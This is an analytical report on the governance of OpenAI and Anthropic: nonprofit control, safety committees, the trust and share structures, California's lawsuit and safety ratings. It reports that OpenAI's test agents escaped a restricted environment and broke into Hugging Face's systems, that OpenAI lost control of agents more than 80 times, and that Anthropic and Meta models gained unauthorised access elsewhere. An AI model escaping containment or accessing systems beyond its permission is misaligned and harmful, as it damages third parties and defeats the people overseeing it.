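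A committee of part-time directors may also struggle to use its powers. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that its value would depend on its members and their relationship with OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at the company, wanted the committee to be more independent. Not For Private Gain asked for full-time staff and outside experts. Without them, the committee would have to rely on OpenAI's own account of its models. When Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance a year later, the group still regarded the rule that safety decisions may serve only the mission as the most important concession.

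The shareholders' power to remove directors is less dangerous than it looks, because removal takes a two-thirds vote and the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares. If the nonprofit voted against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it (0.667 ÷ 0.74), which would take unusual agreement among investors. If the nonprofit's stake fell to 15%, that figure would drop to 78%. The yearly limit on removals also protects the board, and the nonprofit chooses the replacements. Even so, an unsuccessful threat of removal could discourage a director from annoying investors.

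A less noticed change to the rules for dismissing the chief executive may matter more. Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk's side, said that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the PBC's non-employee directors, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough to dismiss Altman. The nonprofit could still replace directors who refused to act, but it would first have to confront those of its own members who sit on the company's board. The MOU's conditions do not mention dismissing the chief executive.

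## OpenAI's first year under the attorneys general's conditions

Outsiders can check only a minority of the promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general in October 2025. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them in early September 2026. The group rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, because nothing suggested otherwise. It had doubts about the remaining seven or thought it too early to judge them.

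The table covers the promises that matter most for control and safety. It draws mainly on that review and adds an appointment OpenAI made a few days later.

| Promise | What is public | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | It still holds the special shares | Whether it would ever choose people the company did not want |
| A second director serves only the nonprofit | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 | How much influence he has |
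| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The company's charter contains the rule | What directors considered in any particular decision |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Its chair has testified to two formal requests for delay | Which models, when and why |
| The company supplies the staff and resources the nonprofit needs | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight | The support agreement between the two |
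| Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only manager on the board | How the board judged directors' business ties |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | No report by early September 2026 | – |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Nothing | When they met and what they discussed |

### The second nonprofit-only director

OpenAI had a year to have a director other than Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serve only on the nonprofit's board. It chose Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. Not For Private Gain had asked in November 2025 for a new director with expertise in the nonprofit's safety duties, and Christiano fits that description well. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

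California's condition is open to some argument because it requires that "at least one current NFP director" serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved one of those people off the company's board. That would have reduced the number of people on both boards, which adding a newcomer did not. Delaware's version, published by the Delaware Department of Justice, requires only that two directors not serve on the company's board. Christiano plainly satisfies that version, and OpenAI's critics have accepted that he satisfies California's too.

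OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July. They run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The MOU lets the company's own board decide whether such ties compromise a director's independence, so OpenAI can count both men as independent without explaining why.

### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that the nonprofit still has some control is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that there had been no pushback. This makes it unlikely that the committee simply approves whatever it receives. But the committee has existed since 2024, so some or all of these delays may have come before the attorneys general set their conditions. It is also unclear whether they lasted days or months.

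The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Although that is a reasonable answer about research, it raises concerns about oversight, because the attorneys general kept the committee under the nonprofit so that the company would not be the only judge of its own safety.

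Under the California Attorney General's MOU, the nonprofit's board decides if the nonprofit and the company disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, so its directors cannot easily blame the company for a shortage of staff. If the committee has too few people, the board has probably not insisted on more. However, the support agreement is private, so the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about.

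In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI may have broken the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. It points out that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised there was no need to stop them.

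The advice was poor, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI broke the rule. The rule binds the company's directors and the committee's members, and there is no public evidence that any of them knew about the warnings. A director who did know could also claim that going ahead served the mission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future is safer if power over AI is widely distributed. Someone who believes this can favour speed for reasons unrelated to shareholders.

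The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded stricter conditions for the tests if somebody had told it about the problem. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

OpenAI's written safety rules are also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime. In May it had published a second, narrower document to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain sees the narrower scope as a sign that OpenAI is less committed to whatever the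 document leaves out. But OpenAI may have promised less simply because this document carries penalties, as most companies would. OpenAI has also denied breaking the Californian law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The committee exists to make such decisions, but whether it had any part in this one does not appear to be public. If managers stopped the release on their own, the episode reflects well on OpenAI's internal standards but provides little evidence about nonprofit control.

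### The public report and the private meetings

The MOU requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so the first was due by about the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September. The MOU sets no other requirements for the report's contents, so OpenAI could probably comply by listing its products and good works. Not For Private Gain wants to know much more, including what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, when the committee has used its powers, and whether the nonprofit would keep its own powers after a stock-market listing.

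Outsiders know even less about the meetings with the attorneys general. In September, Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. So his office was in contact with OpenAI, though perhaps not through the regular meetings.

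### The critics' report card

In October 2026, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card* to mark the first anniversary of the deal. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups that had pressed Bonta to act against the restructuring, almost certainly wrote it. The report card quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own, and the quotation closely matches the coalition's summary of its letter in *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026).

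The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control of the board but not their intent, which seems fair. Their claim that OpenAI added Christiano "at the last minute" is less fair, because OpenAI added him seven weeks before the deadline. They may be right that OpenAI was responding to the uproar over Hugging Face, which had begun less than two months earlier.

Some of their claims about safety are wrong or overstated. They wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere on the same page they said the closures happened over about two years. One of the four, the Superalignment team, broke up in May 2024, before the restructuring. They also wrote that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The MOU requires the company to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, but sets no staffing level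 for the committee.

Their most serious charge is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, as Business Standard also reported. But the MOU protects a different text, the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and requires the company to have the same mission. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, found no change to that mission since the deal and rated the promise as kept. The group describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely".

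OpenAI therefore does not seem to have broken any promise to California by changing its tax filings, and the rule on safety decisions is still in the company's charter. The shorter wording also matches the mission in the OpenAI Charter, published years earlier. Still, OpenAI had no obvious need to delete a reassuring word while regulators were deciding how far to rely on it.

### Conflicts of interest

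The *OpenAI Report Card* calls OpenAI's business with companies in which its leaders hold stakes "self-dealing". Most of the facts came out at Musk's trial. According to the campaigners, Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in the chip maker Cerebras, and Taylor runs Sierra, which OpenAI calls a partner. They put the Cerebras contract at $20 billion, though other accounts put it at $10 billion. But self-dealing implies that someone gained at OpenAI's expense, which nobody has yet proved, and Altman says he recused himself.

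The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman in May 2026 and opened an investigation into the matter. Ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. The Wall Street Journal described this scrutiny as Republican, so party politics may have played a part.

Neither Congress nor the SEC enforces a charity's mission. The SEC protects investors, largely by making companies disclose what a buyer of their shares would want to know, including executives' dealings with the company. If OpenAI listed its shares, the public might therefore learn more about its conflicts of interest than it has so far under the MOU.

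In its May letter, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to review its governance. A coalition member said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta in 2025. If true, that would give him grounds to reopen the matter, but outsiders cannot test the allegation because they do not know what OpenAI told his office.

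### The Foundation's money

When OpenAI restructured, Taylor valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and the New York Times reported in December that the Foundation had $167 billion in assets. Nearly all of this is stock in OpenAI, which has not gone public, so any figure depends on the company valuation used and on how much new shares have diluted the stake.

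In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.6% of $167 billion. Not For Private Gain notes that a private foundation would have to pay out 5%, or more than $8 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, because the Foundation cannot easily sell shares in an unlisted company, and selling them would weaken its protection against a shareholder vote to remove directors.

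The critics also ask who benefits from the Foundation's spending. The Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed corporate funds. If the Foundation pays for things that OpenAI Group would otherwise have funded, some of the charity's money in effect goes to the company's shareholders.

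### How California went from approval to a lawsuit

Bonta's public attitude to OpenAI changed greatly in 14 months. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety. A month later he accepted the restructuring and promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. In April 2026 OpenAI was still taking its own complaints to his office. It asked him and Delaware's attorney general to investigate Musk's efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

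After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of states questioned OpenAI in a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent on 4 August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

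On 16 November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

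Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the MOU, OpenAI had agreed to give his office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. If he is right, he had not learned what he needed to know about the year's most serious safety failure through those meetings.

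### Why Bonta did not sue under charity law

Bonta's two claims do not depend on OpenAI's charitable origins, and he could have brought the same kind of case against Meta. One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, or conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He did not sue for breach of the MOU or of charitable trust. He argues that AI developers are responsible for working safely "like any business".

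He had practical reasons to choose these claims. They let him concentrate on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did, whereas in a charity case he would probably have to prove what OpenAI's directors knew and that they neglected the mission. The Unfair Competition Law also carries penalties, which the MOU lacks, but they are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court found one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, though it might find many more violations, for instance by counting misleading statements separately. The orders he wants could cost OpenAI far more, because they would make it change how it tests models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

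His choice does not mean that he thinks OpenAI has kept its promises. The California Attorney General's MOU does not affect either side's rights in other litigation, so he could still bring a charity case. He also accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which comes close to saying that the mission-first rule has failed. But he has not asked a court to enforce that rule, and nobody yet knows how a judge would apply it.

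Suing the Foundation as well as the company put his office in an odd position, because any penalty the Foundation paid would presumably come from the charitable assets his office protects. Still, there is a case for including the Foundation, since its committee had the power to demand better safeguards.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's incident to be arguably the most serious. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the complaint, so the court may have to examine what OpenAI handed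 over.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri says that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. These steps may well make OpenAI's tests safer, but the company took them voluntarily and could drop them. A court order could make some of them binding.

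At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers. OpenAI had promised in the MOU to keep protecting teenagers. The company says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Delaware has been less prominent than California. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said after the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a similar Delaware case in its report on California's suit. Jennings may still be better placed than California's attorney general to ask a court to enforce OpenAI's mission, because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware.

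## How Anthropic's trust and share structure have been judged

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission as California's and Delaware's supervise the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit. The main outside check on Anthropic's managers is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic designed when it was a private company. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after giving its founders new powers that change how much the trust can do.

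### From a committee to a trust

Anthropic provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the agreements for its first major fundraising round, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. It then replaced the committee with the present trust and gave its newer investors their own board seat.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the development nonprofits Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative respectively; Zach Robinson, interim head of the nonprofit Effective Ventures US; and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to Morley and colleagues, trustees must consider the views of the company's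 directors and chief executive on new trustees but need not follow them.

Christiano left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute and is now the newest director of OpenAI's nonprofit. By January 2026 Shah was the only original trustee left, and Fried and Reiter name just two others, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. That left two of the five seats empty a month before investors valued the company at $380 billion. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, has since joined.

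Besides electing directors, the trustees advise the company and can ask it for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidences, or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. Under the charter in force before the listing, the trust was entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is very little time to replace directors about to approve a merger. Fried and Reiter write that the trust had no vetoes, although a table in their paper lists one over changes to the company's public benefit.

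The trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, but its share of the board grew as the company raised money, and by April 2026 it had four of seven. Those four were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent; and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust's majority therefore depended on one of the company's most senior managers, who would have found it hard to act as an outside check on management.

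### What each class of shares does

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes. The amended prospectus sets out five classes of shares, according to Financial Express.

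| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, or 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
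| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |

Class F and Class T each consist of a single share. Neither carries any right to profits, and nor do the Class E shares.

Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the votes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder also held about 3.2% of the ordinary Class A shares after the offering, a stake that carries 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the votes (50.1 + 7 × 1.6) with about 22% of the Class A shares.

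The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the founders have large ones. A founder with 238 million shares held about $23 billion of stock at the first day's closing price, and each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity. The pledge weakens their motive to put profit first but doesn't remove it, because 20% of $23 billion is $4.6 billion, and a founder may also want more to give away.

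The directors whom the trust elects can also have a financial interest in Anthropic. Hastings holds a small number of its shares, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering. He could not take that money back for himself, but he might still care how the investment does.

Class N shares partly address the problem of superstakeholders, the indispensable suppliers and employees who also own large stakes. A strategic partner with Class N shares cannot vote against a cautious board, but it can still threaten to withhold computing power or further investment, which no share class can prevent.

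The founders' special share is not permanent. A founder who quits the company, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for cause leaves Founder LLC. Once only two founders or their chosen successors remain, Anthropic begins to phase out the share. After that, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A hostile bidder could then replace only about a third of the board in any year.

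### Who can end the trust

When Anthropic created the trust, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change its terms. The trustees and directors could agree on a change, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a board majority. The trustees and stockholders can still agree on one. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the terms without the trustees, and Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

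*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, focused on the stockholders' power to act alone. It criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and for not showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter agree that stockholders have this power but consider it an advantage. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who can lose their positions will push the company in the direction they want but back off before investors revolt.

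Fried and Reiter also expect investors to leave the trust alone when humanity really is in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. But the trustees and the investors would probably disagree about whether the danger was real. Investors who thought the trustees were exaggerating would feel justified in removing them, and the evidence might not settle the question until it was too late.

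Anthropic had not disclosed the majority required to end the trust by May 2026, when Fried and Reiter wrote. Because the founders have new votes, it also matters which shares count. If ending the trust takes two-thirds of the votes and the Class F share counts, outside investors could not do it alone, because they have only about 39%. The founders, with 61%, would need about one in seven of the outsiders' votes. If only Class A shares count, outside investors acting alone would need about 86% of the shares that the founders do not own, which is possible but unlikely.

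On either assumption, the founders can probably protect the trust from outside investors. That answers much of the early criticism, as long as the founders want to protect it. If the trustees fell out with the founders, the trust would be much less secure.

### A vote with the seventh seat in dispute

With the listing, Daniela Amodei moved to one of the three board seats that Class A and Class F shareholders elect, so she no longer counts as one of the trust's four directors. But a founder-controlled board committee can now help overrule one of the trust's four appointments, as Fried explains in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Fried thinks these changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed.

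One board seat could decide whether a dangerous model is released. Suppose tests suggest a new model could help people make biological weapons, and fixing it would take four months and cost $6 billion in sales. The three directors the trust freely chose want to wait. The three elected by shareholders, who are in effect the founders' choices, want to release the model with a few extra safeguards. Directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully vote either way. Suppose also that the seventh director, who would break the tie, needs both the trust's nomination and the nominating committee's consent.

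The seventh director decides the vote, because each side could replace its own three directors if they wavered but could not remove the other side's three. If the committee has accepted the trust's preferred candidate, who also wants to wait, the board votes 4–3 for delay. If the trust had to accept someone closer to the founders, the board may vote 4–3 for release.

The seat might also be empty because the trust and the committee cannot agree. The vote is then 3–3, and the motion fails because a board normally needs a majority to act. If managers need the board's approval to release a model, they have to wait, but if they can release it unless the board stops them, they can go ahead, and the founders could get their way just by leaving the seat unfilled.

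Fried is probably right that the committee's power will matter little in ordinary business, on which most directors will agree. But Anthropic created the trust for extreme cases, when a board is most likely to split. In those cases, the loss of one secure vote could change the outcome.

The trust's directors will not always be more cautious than the founders. The founders left OpenAI partly because of their views on safety, while Hastings and Narasimhan are known for running large companies. If the founders wanted to delay a model and the trust's directors wanted to release it, the same rules would help the founders delay it, because the committee's power favours the founders' judgement whether or not it is cautious.

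### The "controlled company" exemption

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group can elect most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

This is awkward because Anthropic set up the trust as an independent check on the company, yet the trust's power over the board allows a senior manager to sit on the committee. That committee also appears to be the one that can help overrule a trust appointment. A company usually seeks this exemption because a founder or parent company controls it. Investors can at least assume that such a controller wants the shares to do well, but Anthropic's trustees own no shares.

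Anthropic has not used every exemption available to it. Most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee gives safety a regular place in the board's work, though two part-time directors can examine only a limited amount.

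### Could OpenAI's crisis happen at Anthropic?

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023 could not happen at Anthropic. Dario Amodei was more cautious, telling TIME that the company's checks and balances made it "much harder" for such a crisis to happen.

The trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, but it elects most of the board, which can. Anthropic consulted Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser, while designing the trust. She said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic.

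Before the listing, another rule may have prevented the trust's four directors from dismissing the chief executive on their own. Some board decisions needed the votes of either 61% of the directors or a particular director chosen by investors. Four of seven is 57%, so the trust's directors would have needed at least one more vote. The rule applied to matters listed in an agreement that Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not tell whether dismissing the chief executive was among them. Press accounts of the prospectus do not mention the rule.

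The founders' position is now a stronger deterrent to dismissing Dario Amodei. They hold senior posts in research, computing and other parts of the business, and several might resign if the board dismissed him. They could also use their votes to replace the three directors whom shareholders elect. The trust's directors would have to expect a revolt at least as serious as the one at OpenAI.

Amodei's version of the claim is therefore well supported, and Israel's is too strong. But some features that make a crisis less likely also make it harder for directors to remove a chief executive they have lost confidence in. That may look like stability to an investor but not to someone worried about a reckless chief executive.

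### What investors and governance advisers think

Investors seem to have paid little attention to the trust. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times (republished in The Irish Times) that investment managers called him for months before the listing but rarely asked about the company's governance. He thought they should have asked, because he expects Anthropic to choose safety over money, which might put some of them off.

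Analysts had expected governance to matter more. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5, the widest in its assessment. The open questions were whether the founders would get control and whether the trust would keep its status. The founders did get control, and the trust kept its status with somewhat less power.

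Anthropic's shares showed no obvious discount for the trust on their first day of trading. PitchBook had estimated that they were worth $79. Anthropic sold them at $83, with orders for about six times the number available, and they closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares might have fetched more without the trust, so the price cannot show whether investors approve of it. Investors may believe that safety is good for business, or doubt that the trust will ever cost them much. Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital suggested a simpler reason for buying: "You have to own it. The question is at what price?"

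Advisers on corporate governance were more cautious. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long criticised founders whose votes exceed their financial stakes, and earlier in the year it complained about Elon Musk's control of SpaceX. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, said it would "wait and see" how Anthropic's structure worked, but that the founders were ultimately accountable to themselves. Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School could not think of a comparable company and called the arrangement "an interesting experiment".

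Members of the public may not share Davis's concern about accountability to shareholders. The structure is supposed to limit the influence of shareholders who want faster releases. But his remark also applies to the mission. If four founders decided that the company had to take a risk to stay ahead, no outside shareholder could outvote them, and the trustees would have to rely on directors whose majority is no longer secure.

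Fried also objected on practical grounds, telling Gioino that managers have to win over the trust or its directors as well as investors, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. That is a real drawback, though a safeguard has to be able to slow a company down sometimes. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever let self-appointed guardians of a mission override investors in this way: Anthropic, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not copy the arrangement when they left OpenAI and founded their own companies.

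### What a prospectus can and cannot establish

The prospectus is better evidence about Anthropic's structure than the company's blog posts. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to describe the share classes accurately, including the unfavorable parts.

According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the structure has no direct precedent among public companies and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Such risk warnings protect a company from later complaints, so its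 lawyers have reason to include even unlikely risks. The warnings show that the board may put safety first and that investors have been told so, but not how often the board will do it.

The law also protects only investors. A shareholder who lost money because the prospectus misdescribed the trust might have a claim, but someone who trusted Anthropic because of the same description and was later harmed by its technology would need another legal basis for suing.

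Anthropic gave some examples of restraint. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled in cybersecurity, and chose not to develop image and video generators, to keep its computing power for research and safety. These decisions may have reduced its sales, but focusing on fewer products can also be good business. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the trustees had to press for either decision.

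### Has the trust ever opposed management?

There appears to be no public case of the trust acting against the wishes of Anthropic's managers. Its known decisions are appointments, which managers seem to have welcomed. When the trust chose Narasimhan, for example, Daniela Amodei praised him in Anthropic's announcement.

This is weak evidence that the trust is ineffective. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees might agree with the managers, or might have persuaded them in private. Managers who know that the trust can replace directors may also avoid proposals that would provoke it. But an outsider would see the same thing if the trustees deferred to the company.

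Anthropic made a decision in February 2026 that seems to have been well within the trust's purpose. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite, the company had previously paused work on models it might classify as dangerous, but said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. The trustees may have supported the change, since a pause does less good when others continue. They do not seem to have explained their view publicly, so people who rely on them to judge such questions cannot tell whether they objected, agreed or had any say.

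On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026). The founders' votes make it easier for him to keep that promise when shareholders want faster releases. If he wanted to break it, the trustees could try to stop him through the board, but they would need all four of their directors to agree.

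## Comparing governance and conduct across AI companies

If nonprofit control or a public-benefit charter makes a company safer, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave better than developers without such structures. Safety ratings of AI companies by several organisations allow a rough comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in the two main ratings, but it is hard to tell whether their structures are the reason.

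### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition of the index, from July 2026, covers nine companies. Seven AI researchers and governance specialists graded them on evidence that the institute's staff had collected up to 3 June, mostly company documents and press reports. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also answered a questionnaire. Elon Musk's xAI did not, though it had for earlier editions.

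The reviewers gave letter grades in six areas, each grading the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall grade. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

Governance and accountability, one of the six areas, has four indicators. Three concern whistleblowing: whether a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of short-term profit, and the institute gives public-benefit status and capped returns as examples of what counts. A company can therefore earn a better grade for its structure even if that structure has never changed a decision.

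This credit could be large. On the American grading scale, an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and a C− 1.7. If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally and gave Anthropic an A for structure and Google DeepMind an F, structure alone would create a one-point difference in their overall grades. The actual gap between Anthropic's B and Google DeepMind's C− is 1.3 points.

The companies' whistleblowing policies hardly differ. The institute scored them from 0 to 10 on 29 features, and Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, while Google disclosed much of its policy only in the questionnaire. The companies' conduct differs more. The institute knew of no recent retaliation case at Anthropic, whereas Meta won a ruling under which a former director faces a $50,000 penalty each time she disparages the company.

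Two of the reviewers had some connection to the disputes over OpenAI. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, whose staff helped to organise the Not For Private Gain letter, and Stuart Russell was a witness at Musk's trial. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. The reviewers don't appear to have favoured Musk, since they gave his company xAI a failing grade. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected to the method. It told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

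The grades are also out of date. Reviewers finished collecting evidence before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and Anthropic's listing gave its founders new powers. They received a description of Anthropic's trust that had not been updated since the summer of 2025.

### A rating of written commitments

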